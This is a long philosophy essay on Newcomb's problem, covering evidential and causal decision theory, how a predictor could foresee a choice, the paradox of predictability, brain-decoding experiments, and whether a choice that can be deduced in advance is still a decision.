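# Can a Decision Affect a Prediction of It That Was Certain in Advance?

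## What is Newcomb's problem, and what would it mean to affect the prediction?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how someone should choose given what she believes and wants. It describes a choice between two boxes, one of which holds a fortune only if a predictor foresaw a particular choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers still argue about it, mainly because two plausible principles of rational choice give opposite answers. It also raises a general question about decisions. If a predictor has foreseen what someone will do and has already acted on the forecast, can that person still affect the prediction by making up her mind now?

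### The boxes and the order of events

Nozick restated the case for general readers in 1974, in a *Scientific American* column by Martin Gardner, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A being with a long record of correct predictions (perhaps a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains) has set out two boxes. One holds $1,000, which the agent can see in most later versions. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing. It left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing, or if it foresaw that she would let a coin toss or other random event decide for her. She knows these rules but not what the predictor foresaw.

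| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The order of events matters as much as the payoffs:

1. The agent is in some earlier state, with a certain brain, character and way of reasoning.
2. The predictor studies that state, makes its prediction, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
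3. The agent learns of the problem.
4. The agent chooses.

In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before she chooses, when she knows nothing of any boxes. Nozick's wording left open whether the agent hears of the problem before or after the prediction, and a number of Gardner's readers wrote in to say that their answer depended on this. If the prediction came after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor would detect their resolve. Some added that they hoped to switch to both boxes at the last minute, and Nozick remarked that they "gave the predictor too little credit". If the prediction came before they had thought about the problem, they would take both boxes, since their deliberation could no longer affect the prediction. The textbook puts the agent in this second,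 harder position.

### Two arguments, two answers

The case for taking both boxes rests on dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that comes out better whatever the facts are. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Either way, the agent gains $1,000 by taking both. Nozick imagines that the opaque box has a transparent back, through which someone has been looking for a week. It would be odd if this changed the problem, yet the onlooker can see that the agent would do better with both boxes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who knows the contents and has agreed to signal which choice is better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent can follow the advice without seeing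 the signal or even having such a friend.

The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen the player's choice, so someone who takes both boxes will almost certainly leave with $1,000, and someone who takes one will almost certainly leave with $1 million. Nearly all the rich players took one box. Defenders of two-boxing reply that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but booking business class doesn't make anyone rich. On their view, the million was already in the box when the one-boxers chose, and they gave up $1,000 by not taking the other box too.

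Nozick thought both arguments were powerful, and he saw the task as explaining what is wrong with one of them rather than just repeating the other.

### The same choice in two formulas

Each argument corresponds to a general theory of choice. Both theories score an act by averaging what it might yield, weighted by probability, but they differ in which probability they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best evidence of good results. For an act A and possible states of the world S1 and S2, its formula is:

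V(A) = P(S1 given A) × u(A and S1) + P(S2 given A) × u(A and S2)

Here "P(S1 given A)" is the probability that the agent assigns to S1 on learning that she does A, and u is the value of the outcome, which for simplicity can be its value in dollars. Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, also use. Then:

- V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
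- V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. Robert Stalnaker, in his *Letter to David Lewis* (written in 1972, published in 1980), proposed the formula that started it. He replaced "the probability of S given A" with the probability that S would be the case if the agent were to do A:

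U(A) = P(if A, then S1) × u(A and S1) + P(if A, then S2) × u(A and S2)

The choice does not cause the prediction, so the probability p that the million would be there is the same for either act.

- U(one box) = p × $1,000,000
- U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy affects the scores only through p, which depends on what the agent expects herself to do. If she is nearly sure that she will take one box, p is close to 0.99, and one-boxing scores about $990,000 and two-boxing about $991,000. If she is nearly sure that she will take both, p is close to 0.01, and the scores are about $10,000 and $11,000. Other versions of CDT reach the same result by different calculations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* describes David Lewis's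 version, which averages over complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's act. In Newcomb's problem these hypotheses are "the million is there whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", and the calculation gives the same scores as before.

For an agent who is nearly sure to take both boxes, EDT and CDT agree that two-boxing is worth about $11,000. They disagree about one-boxing, the act she is not going to perform, which EDT values at $990,000 and CDT at about $10,000. Stalnaker wrote that the agent, having taken both boxes, should bet that she has missed the million, and that if she had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that she had got the million. He saw no ground for regret in this, because by acting differently she could have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

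EDT has its own awkward consequence, which is that an agent should sometimes pay a large sum to avoid learning a fact that bears directly on her choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets an example as an exercise. Before the agent chooses, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. A follower of EDT should pay. If she saw the contents, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and people who take both boxes have mostly found the opaque one empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate in this situation too, refusing has an expected value of $11,000, while paying and then taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $890,000.

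How good must the predictor be before EDT favours one box? Let q be the probability that the prediction is right, the same for either choice. One-boxing scores q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing scores (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One-boxing is ahead when

q × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, that is, when q > 0.5005.

Under EDT, the two choices are equally good if the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, and taking one box is better if the predictor is any more accurate. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the same figure. This threshold assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and it depends on the ratio of the two sums. With $900,000 in the visible box, it would be 95%. The calculation also assumes that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that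 forecasts "both" for everyone will be right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer will get nothing.

So the conflict between the theories does not need a predictor with uncanny powers. One slightly better than a coin will do, although the intuitive pull of one-boxing is much weaker there. (Whether anything new happens when error becomes impossible is a further question.)

### Three things that "affect" could mean

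In the 1974 column, Nozick used "affect" in two ways, distinguishing actions that "influence or affect the states" from actions that merely "affect our judgments about whether the states obtain". Yudkowsky and Soares have since argued for a third relation that fits neither description. Whether a decision can affect a prediction of it depends on which of these three relations "affect" refers to.

**Causing the prediction.** One event has causal influence on another if changing the first from outside would change the second. Suppose a gust of wind pushed the agent's hand from one box to two at the last moment. The prediction and the contents of the box would not change. In this sense the choice does not affect the prediction, unless causes can work backward in time, which Stalnaker explicitly set aside. This answer depends on the order of events. Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes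 a predictor that may wait and fill the box only after watching the agent choose. When it waits, her choice causes the contents in the ordinary way, and nobody has a reason to take both boxes.

**Being evidence of the prediction.** One event depends evidentially on another if learning of the other changes its probability. The prediction depends on the choice in this way, because once the agent learns that she is taking one box, she should be 99% confident that the predictor foresaw it. But one event can be evidence of another without influencing it, and Nozick gives an example in which acting on such evidence looks absurd. A man does not know which of two men, S or T, was his father. S carried a dominant gene for a disease that kills in middle age, and people who inherit the gene also inherit a tendency toward scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he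 reasons that an academic career would make it likely that S was his father, so he takes up baseball. His choice of career is evidence of who his father was but cannot affect it, and Nozick calls his reasoning "perfectly wild".

Defenders of CDT think Newcomb's problem is really the same case. But Nozick warned that a clear case does not settle a hard one just by resembling it, since whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently.

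**Fixing the prediction logically.** Yudkowsky and Soares think there is such a reason. Unlike a gene or a lesion, a predictor builds a model of the agent and reasons about what she will do. They compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but the match is more than a statistical regularity because both displays follow from the same sum. Similarly, if the predictor reached its forecast by following the agent's own reasoning, the forecast and the choice both follow from the result of that reasoning. Functional decision theory, their rival to CDT and EDT, builds on this relation.

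In the logical sense, then, whether the decision affects the prediction depends on how the predictor works. If it models the agent's reasoning, the two are linked, as tightly as the model is accurate. If it reaches the same 99% accuracy using some correlate of her choice, such as her age or handwriting, there is no such link, although the evidence is just as strong. *Newcomb's Problem*, an Alignment Forum page, describes the output of the agent's decision algorithm as something that would "affect" both the prediction and the decision. That output is the answer to a problem, like the sum of two numbers, and is distinct from the movement of her hand toward a box, which comes after the prediction and doesn't change it.

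Some textbooks give "logical" dependence a stricter meaning. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible. By that test, the choice and a 99% accurate prediction are independent, since all four cells of the payoff table remain possible.

Much of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem comes from starting with one of these senses and ending with another. Gardner's correspondence has examples on both sides. The readers who hoped to switch at the last minute began with the true causal claim that a late change of mind cannot alter the prediction, then assumed the false evidential claim that the prediction would not match the change. Robert Heppe, who favoured one box, shifted the other way, from evidence to causation, when he called the situation "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first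 and openly". If the human did move first and openly, the choice would cause the predictor's response, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice is only evidence of that response.

Clarifying the word "affect" does not end the dispute. Nozick's two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. A careful follower of EDT can accept that her choice has no causal effect on what is in the opaque box. They agree on what depends on what, and in which sense, but disagree about which kind of dependence should guide a choice. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis praised the noncausal theory as simple, elegant and powerful, but concluded that it is "not quite right" because of Newcomb problems.

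### How philosophers divide

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 philosophical questions. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The figures add up to slightly over 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option. The other 714 philosophers, 40% of the sample, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

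Specialists lean much further toward two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks down the answers by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. By contrast, of the first 148 of Gardner's readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Neither group is large, and the readers selected themselves by writing in. The survey also asked only which boxes to take, so the 31.2% who answered "one box" cannot be read as the share who think a decision affects the prediction. A philosopher might give that answer because she accepts EDT, because she thinks her reasoning fixes the prediction logically, or because she believes in backward causation.

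## How could a predictor work out a decision before it is made?

Nozick gave his predictor a long record of success but said little about how it works, beyond a remark about measuring people's brains. The method matters because it determines which events cause which. A predictor could use statistics about similar people, read the agent's brain, run a simulation of her, deduce what a program will do from its code, or receive information from the future. Her choice can causally influence the prediction only if the predictor receives information from the future. The other methods rely on earlier facts, and they differ in how easily a last-minute change of mind could make the prediction wrong.

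### Statistics about similar people

The simplest predictor uses statistics about people like the agent and knows nothing about how she thinks. It might know her age and occupation, and that 90% of people of that age and occupation take one box. The causal structure is a fork, because her background both influences her choice and supplies the facts that the predictor looks up. No causal path runs from the choice to the prediction.

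She can defeat this predictor by changing her mind, because it has no information about what sets her apart from her group. But she shouldn't count on it. Many people in the statistics also wavered at the last minute, and the 90% who took one box include those who wavered first. She beats the forecast only if she is one of the other 10%.

Suppose she knows which facts the predictor uses. She also knows her own age and occupation, so she can look up the forecast herself, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The "tickle defence" of EDT applies the same idea to a medical example in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking, since smoking is evidence of the gene. Defenders of EDT reply that the smoker can feel the desire and infer from it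 that she probably has the gene, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a book by Arif Ahmed, doubts that rational people always know their own desires. If they don't, the defence fails. Whether or not it does, the choice is evidence of a statistical forecast only while the agent doesn't know the facts the predictor has measured.

### Reading the brain

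A brain scan also produces a fork, but here the common cause is the state of the agent's brain on the evening of the scan. That state leads to the forecast, and so to the money in the box. It also leads to her choice, through a night's sleep and some minutes of deliberation.

Whether this predictor can foresee a last-minute change of mind depends on what causes it. If she always gets greedy at the end, that tendency was already in her brain during the scan, and a predictor that understood the scan well enough would have foreseen the switch. Gardner's readers who planned a last-minute switch overlooked this. If something after the scan causes the change, such as a phone call or a noise in the street, the predictor must have foreseen that event as well to predict the switch.

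Without Nozick's rule against leaving the choice to chance, some agents would be impossible to predict. *Newcomb's Paradox*, a paper from Constructor Theory, a research programme in the foundations of physics, describes an agent whose choice follows the result of a quantum measurement. A perfect forecast of that choice would violate quantum mechanics, but the predictor may still foresee that she will consult the measurement, which is all Nozick's rule requires.

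### Running a simulation

A predictor could instead build a copy of the agent, put it in front of identical boxes, watch what it chooses, and use that choice to decide whether to put the million in the real box. The agent's original state leads to the copy's choice, and so to the contents of the box. The same state also leads to her own choice, which comes later and has no causal influence on the contents. If the copy is exact and its surroundings match hers, changing her mind at the last minute won't make the prediction wrong, because the copy changed its mind at the same point.

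If the predictor simulates the agent exactly, the agent in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. Any clue she could use to work out which she is would be available to only one of them, so the two would be reasoning from different information and the simulation would not be exact.

The argument for opening one box on the Constructor Theory site relies on this. The agent is an automaton, programmed to get as many puppies as possible, that can open box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B always holds one puppy. Box A holds three if the predictor's simulation opened only A, and one if the simulation opened both. The automaton therefore gets three puppies if it opens A alone and two if it opens both. When the simulation runs, nobody has filled box A yet, so the simulation should open A alone. The actual automaton has the same program and the same inputs,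 so it will do the same.

CDT can accept this reasoning, because the copy's choice causes the contents of the box in the ordinary way. In the dollar version, let s be the probability that the agent assigns to being the copy, and suppose she cares about what the original takes home. If she is the copy, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the original's box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is ahead when

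s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

that is, when s is greater than 1 in 1,001. With one copy and one original, she might put s at one half, and then one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing. The puppy version has closer stakes, and there s must be greater than one third.

This result holds only if the copy can wonder which of the two it is. If the predictor used a cruder model, the agent would have no reason to think that she might be inside it. The copy must also care about the original's winnings rather than its own. Even then, the argument doesn't show that the original's choice affects the prediction. If the agent is the original, her choice has no causal influence on what is in the box, but she can't rule out that she is the copy, whose choice does.

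Something similar could happen without computers. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* imagines a pill that stops people from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter offers a woman who has just taken one a choice between an opaque box and that box plus a visible $10. He tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box holds $1,000 for her favourite charity if she took only that box then, and nothing if she took both. The post presents this as a Newcomb problem that a reasonable person could believe she was in. Suppose the experimenter really does run it on two successive days. On the first day she hears the same speech, although it is false, and her choice determines what goes into the box on the second. She cannot tell from memory which day it is, so she is in much the same position as someone who may be a simulation.

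Whether this kind of simulation is a forecast is also debatable. Constructor Theory treats free will as the capacity to create new knowledge when making a choice, and nobody can have that knowledge before someone creates it. On this view, the simulation makes the decision early, and the predictor only reads the result.

### Deducing the output of a program

When the agent is a program, a predictor can read the code and infer the output. The code then leads both to the prediction, which determines the contents of the box, and to the choice the program makes when it runs. This is a fork again, but the predictor may not need to reproduce the program's reasoning. If the program always ends by returning "one box", whatever the earlier lines compute, the predictor can skip those lines. Since the predictor has not run a copy of the program, the agent has no reason to wonder whether it is a copy.

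If the agent is a program, a last-minute change of mind would have to be written in its code, perhaps as a line that switches to both boxes in the final second, and a predictor that has read the code will have taken that line into account. Only something from outside the code, such as a later signal or a random number from a physical device, could make the program's output differ from what the predictor deduced.

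### Information from the future

Suppose instead that the predictor receives a signal from the future. The causal path starts at the choice, runs back to the prediction, and then runs forward to the money. The agent cannot make the prediction wrong by changing her mind at the last minute, because the signal depends on what she finally does. In a passage quoted in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig 1987), Nozick compares such a predictor to a bystander who watches the agent open the box, and says that "there is no problem" and that she should take one box.

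*Tachyons, Time Travel, and Divine Omniscience* (Craig, 1988) discusses tachyons, hypothetical particles that always travel faster than light and might carry such a signal. According to relativity theory, two observers moving apart could use tachyons to exchange messages so that the reply arrived before the question was sent. The physicist Gregory Benford and two co-authors derived a contradiction from this by describing an exchange that would take place if and only if it did not. A agrees to send a message at 3:00, to arrive at 2:00, if and only if she has received nothing from B at 1:00. B agrees to send a message at 2:00, to arrive at 1:00, if and only if he receives hers.

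Many writers concluded that tachyons do not exist. Paul Horwich objected to the parallel argument against time travel. In his view, the contradiction shows only that time travel and a device of this sort cannot both exist, so travel into the past might still be possible in a world where nobody had built one. Others, including Padgett in *Divine Foreknowledge and the Arrow of Time*, reject backward causation altogether.

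Craig identifies the predictor with God and denies that God needs a signal. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had objected that foreknowledge of the choice would require causation backward in time. Craig answers that Mackie has confused causation with truth. If the agent takes one box on Friday, then the statement "she will take one box on Friday" was already true on Monday. Her choice makes the statement true, but it doesn't cause anything on Monday. God knows all true statements, so God knew this one and put the million in the box.

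Craig's answer explains why God's belief must match the choice, but it is less successful at ruling out causation. Suppose a gust of wind had pushed the agent's hand to both boxes. Craig would have to say that God would then have believed something different on Monday and left the box empty. If changing the choice from outside would have changed where the money went, the choice has causal influence on the money in the ordinary sense, whether or not Craig calls it that. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Huw Price goes further and thinks that anyone who believes the box's contents depend evidentially on her choice must also believe that they depend causally on it, even in the original problem.

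### When the agent hears the prediction

Even an all-knowing predictor has to consider how a person would respond to its announcement. Craig remarks in *Divine Foreknowledge and the Paradoxes of Time Travel* that God would never prophesy someone's action if that person would then decide to do something else.

The same limit applies to every predictor. In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven described agents with a "contrapredictive" motive, who want to do the opposite of whatever someone has predicted. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the argument to a few lines. A predictor must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time, and the agent later chooses 0 or 1. Call the prediction P and the act A. The prediction is correct if

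P = A.

But the agent sees the prediction and always does the opposite, so

A = not-P.

For the prediction to be correct, P would have to equal not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that equation.

More knowledge or computing power would not help the predictor. The agent doesn't need to be clever or free, since a simple program that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, will falsify every prediction it receives. The argument also holds if everything is determined. Suppose the predictor finds no solution and writes down 0 by default. The agent will then choose 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can know this in advance. But the predictor can't correctly write down 1, because the agent would then choose 0.

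The argument applies only to agents who are set on defying the prediction. An agent who goes along with every prediction will make either announcement true. Someone who hears that she will help her neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and sees no good reason not to, may well help.

Newcomb's predictor escapes the argument by hiding its forecast. The defiant agent can't do the opposite of a prediction she doesn't know. Knowing that the predictor is accurate doesn't help her. She can conclude only that it has predicted whatever she will do, and she can't do the opposite of what she does. A predictor that knows she will choose 1 can therefore write down 1, seal the envelope, and be right. It must also hide anything it has done because of the forecast, since an agent who could weigh the opaque box or see through it could work out the prediction.

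In Scriven's own version, the agent has the same information and powers as the predictor, so she can work out the forecast without being told it and then defy it. He concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966, and Rummens and Cuypers count them among those who thought that the outcome depends on which side can calculate faster what the other will do.

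Rummens and Cuypers think that the predictor's speed doesn't matter. If it must predict at a fixed time before the act, the agent has time to respond. If it can wait until she can no longer react, it can succeed, but this hardly counts as prediction. They also reject Scriven's conclusion. In a deterministic world, the earlier facts do imply what she will do, and an observer outside the universe could infer it. But a predictor inside the universe may be unable to state the right answer, because its statement is one of the causes of what she does.

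The paradox is still in dispute. In *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, Syrakos (2024) says recent work has concluded that a deterministic universe is fundamentally unpredictable, even to someone who knows its initial state and laws perfectly. He argues against this conclusion. Newcomb's problem can arise whoever is right, as long as the agent doesn't have the forecast and can't work it out.

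### What brain-reading experiments have achieved

Neuroscientists have tried to forecast choices from brain activity, with modest success. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which volunteers chose between two buttons. The researchers screened 36 volunteers, scanned 14 who pressed left and right about equally often, and analysed data from 12. The volunteers lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and watched a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. They then reported which letter was on the screen when they decided. In 88.6% of cases, they reported deciding within the last second before the movement.

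The researchers trained pattern-recognition software to predict from brain activity which button a volunteer would press. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the volunteer was aware of having made it. The blood signal used to measure brain activity lags behind the activity itself, so the actual lead was up to ten seconds.

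The forecasts were not very accurate. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the researchers plot the accuracy of these early signals on a scale that stops at 60%. Even 60% accuracy would be more than enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because its formula would value one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000.

But pressing a button is very different from choosing between Newcomb's boxes. The volunteers knew the task in advance, had no reason to prefer one button, and gained nothing by their choice. The researchers also aligned the recordings to the moment of the press before the software analysed them, and a real forecaster would not yet know that moment. *Predict or classify*, a later paper on decoding brain signals, calls the role of such time-locking "deceptive" in its title. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, admitted that choices between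 houses or jobs "aren't decisions that we can implement very well in our brain scanners", in an interview quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The "free will" experiment* (2010).

In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, Haynes said that his group did not yet know whether people could reverse a decision that the brain had begun to prepare. He later worked on an experiment that tested this, reported in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015). The experiment was a "duel" between people and a computer that monitored their brain waves.

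*Free Will and Neuroscience*, a review article, describes the game. A green light came on, and after about two seconds the players could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light appeared. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used recordings from this phase to train the computer to detect the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that comes before voluntary movement. From then on, the computer switched on the red light when it detected that a press was coming.

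Players could still cancel the movement if the red light appeared more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. If it appeared later, they moved anyway. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which reviews the same experiment, notes that this point of no return probably varies from trial to trial. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett, using a different method, put it at about 130 milliseconds. A newer experiment, *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, measured the pressure people kept on a sensor before moving. They could stop a movement they had partly begun if the pressure had not yet fallen below a certain threshold.

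The red light worked much like an announced prediction. It showed that the computer had predicted a press and gave the player a reason not to press. Players who stopped in time made the prediction false, as Scriven's defiant agents would have done. When the light came too late, the prediction was correct, but only about a movement the player could no longer prevent.

Newcomb's predictor can do far more than the computer in the duel, which forecast whether and when a foot would move but couldn't have predicted which of two options a player would choose. Newcomb's predictor foresees which boxes someone will take after thinking about a problem she hasn't yet heard of, with a million dollars at stake. The computer might not even detect a deliberate choice coming. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the readiness potential seems to precede arbitrary movements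 but not more deliberate choices.

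## If the decision can be deduced in advance, is there still a decision to make?

A predictor that could deduce the agent's choice would know it before she began to think about the boxes. Some people conclude that she has nothing to decide. Once an engineer has wired a circuit and set its inputs, only one output is possible, so nobody asks what the circuit should output. If earlier facts about the agent leave only one possible act, "which boxes should she take?" looks like the same sort of question.

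### The case that there is nothing to choose

A person can choose between two options only if both are open to her. If the predictor can deduce that she will take one box, then taking both was never open to her, even if it felt that way. *Newcomb's Paradox*, a 2012 post on the blog Measuring Shadows, applies this to the conflict between the two decision theories. According to the post, EDT gives distinctive advice only if the predictor is sure whether someone will take one box or two and that person can still do either. The post calls these assumptions contradictory.

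People who hold this no-choice view often present it as a dilemma. If the agent is free, she can choose differently from what the predictor foresaw. If it foresaw one-boxing, she can fool it by taking both boxes, and if it foresaw two-boxing, she may as well take both. If she is not free, she has no decision to make. She is already the sort of person who takes one box or the sort who takes two, and she can only hope that she is the first. On this view, Newcomb's problem seems hard because people confuse being glad to turn out a one-boxer with having a reason to take one box.

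The view can also cover fallible predictors. Suppose a woman bets a man $100,000 that she can predict which side of the bed he will get out of each day for a month, and she is right more than 75% of the time. He had a strong reason to prove her wrong but couldn't, so on this view he was not choosing freely. If she had only predicted that he would get out of bed, her success would show nothing about whether he chose freely, since he wouldn't have been trying to prove her wrong.

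But Newcomb's predictor has not passed this test. One-boxers want it to be right. Two-boxers would gain by fooling it, but the obvious way to do that is to toss a coin, and under the rules anyone who does so gets an empty box. Its record therefore comes from people who had good reason not to make themselves unpredictable. Passing the test would not prove much either, because the man in the bet may be bad at behaving randomly and still be able to weigh reasons and act on them.

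The first half of the dilemma has a different weakness, because it treats a free choice as one that nobody could foresee. If everyone were free in that sense, the predictor could not have a good record, and the problem would no longer be Newcomb's. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses "free" in its ordinary sense. The agent can reconsider after the boxes are filled and reach a new conclusion, even if her act is determined. Neal still recommends taking two boxes when the predictor's accuracy is realistic, and an agent who does so on this view is not hoping to fool the predictor.

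Neal reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought it "idle" to ask what to do in Newcomb's problem if the agent's earlier character determines her choice. Mackie softened this claim for cases where her character does not rigidly fix what she does.

### What the predictor has to trace

Compatibilists think that an act can be determined and still be a genuine choice. Their reply to the no-choice view runs as follows:

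1. The earlier facts lead to the agent's act by way of her deliberation. They make her take one box, for example, by making her find the case for one box convincing.
2. To deduce the act, the predictor must therefore take account of where her deliberation will lead.
3. The agent does not know where it will lead until she gets there.
4. If her deliberation had ended differently, she would have acted differently.

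So the predictor's knowledge does not bypass her deliberation. Spohn's *The Core of Free Will* (2007) makes the first point from the standpoint of an outside observer, for whom the practical deliberation itself ideally causes the act.

The no-choice view is right about some agents, such as the program mentioned earlier that returns "one box" whatever its other lines compute. It would also be right about a person if a device were going to move her hand to one box whatever she concluded. But compatibilists argue that a predictable person still has a decision to make if the result depends on her reasoning.

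A predictor that deduces an agent's choice in advance does not take the decision away from her. If someone types 71 + 12 into a pocket calculator, it is bound to display 83, and an observer can know this in advance by doing the same sum. The calculator still displays 83 because that is what 71 and 12 add up to, not because the observer knew it would. In the same way, the predictor has found out what the agent's reasoning leads to.

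Defenders of the no-choice view answer that the comparison with a calculator supports their side. It makes no sense to ask whether the calculator should display 83 or 84, so if the agent resembles it, it makes no sense to ask what she should do either. They say the compatibilist's agent only discovers what she was always going to do, while decision theory is about choosing the best of several options that are really available.

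This answer leaves out the fact that we hold calculators to a standard. One that displayed 84 would be broken, even if its faulty wiring made 84 inevitable. Decision theory can serve as the same kind of standard for choices. Spohn compares it to logic, which can be used to check whether a conclusion is correct but doesn't prescribe the steps for reaching it. The answer also leaves out a difference between the agent and the calculator. She can ask which act is better, and what she does depends on her answer. Arguing with her about boxes has a point because it can change her mind. This would still be true if she were copied into a computer. The copy would be a program with only one possible output, but it would go through the same doubts and considerations before producing it.

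Some writers accept the word "discover". *Decisions are not about changing the world*, an online essay, treats people as automata who think of themselves as free agents, and describes choosing as learning which possible world one lives in. This fits the third step, since the agent learns something when she decides, but it leaves out the fourth. Someone who reads in her diary what she did last year also learns which world she lives in, but reading it has no effect on what she did.

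Philosophers also disagree about when the decision happens. Neal cites some who think it began, or was even complete, before the predictor filled the boxes, because later thought only brings out a view the agent already held. He objects, surely rightly, that people sometimes reconsider a view and come to a quite different one. A predictor that can deduce the choice will have foreseen any such change of mind, but it doesn't follow that the agent already held her final view when the predictor made its forecast.

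### "It is already settled, so why think about it?"

An old worry about fate is more pressing when the decision can be deduced in advance. The agent might reason that earlier facts have already settled whether she will take one box or both, so thinking about the choice is a waste of effort and she may as well take whatever is nearest.

The mistake is in the last step. "It is settled that I will take one box" does not imply "I will take one box whatever I decide". Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, points out that nobody can decide that 2 + 2 should equal 4 or that the sun should rise tomorrow, because both are true whatever anyone decides. The agent's choice does depend on her deliberation, because earlier facts settle the choice only by settling how she will deliberate. If she gives up thinking and grabs the nearest box, the predictor will have foreseen that, and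 she will have chosen carelessly.

The two-boxer's dominance argument begins, like the fatalist's, with "either the million is there or it isn't", but she treats only the money as fixed whatever she decides, not her own act. She thinks her deliberation determines how many boxes she takes but has no causal influence on what someone put in them yesterday. Both claims can be true, so rejecting fatalism about the choice does not refute two-boxing. A one-boxer who accuses two-boxers of fatalism needs a further argument about the money.

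### Freedom as not yet knowing

Fernandes uses an agent's beliefs to explain why two options can feel open to her when only one of them will happen. She treats an option as available only if her beliefs leave it open that she will decide on it, she is sure that it will happen if she does, and she doesn't think that it will happen anyway. To deliberate, she needs at least two such options that exclude each other.

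The second requirement explains a case from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man in a room with two doors believes that one of them is locked, but has no idea which. He can't sensibly deliberate about which door to open, because he doesn't know whether the door he chooses will open. The agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty, because she knows that she can take one box or two.

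It follows that nobody can be certain of her own decision while she is still making it. Suppose the agent is certain that she will decide on one box. She is also sure that she will do whatever she decides, so she is certain that she will take one box. Taking both is then no longer an option for her, so she has nothing to deliberate about. Fernandes uses "certain" in a practical sense, meaning that the agent treats the matter as settled when planning further, as people do when they assume that a shop will be open at its usual hours.

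Someone else's certainty has no such effect. The agent can be sure that the predictor knows what she will do without knowing it herself, as long as the predictor keeps the forecast hidden. Fernandes also considers a predictor, Sandy, who announces her forecast to Mark, who trusts her completely. She tells him that he will decide to stay at home. If he believes her, he can no longer deliberate about whether to stay, so her prediction that he will *decide* to stay is false. A prediction that he will stay might still be true, but he would stay without having decided to, perhaps acting on instinct or feeling that he had become an instrument of events.

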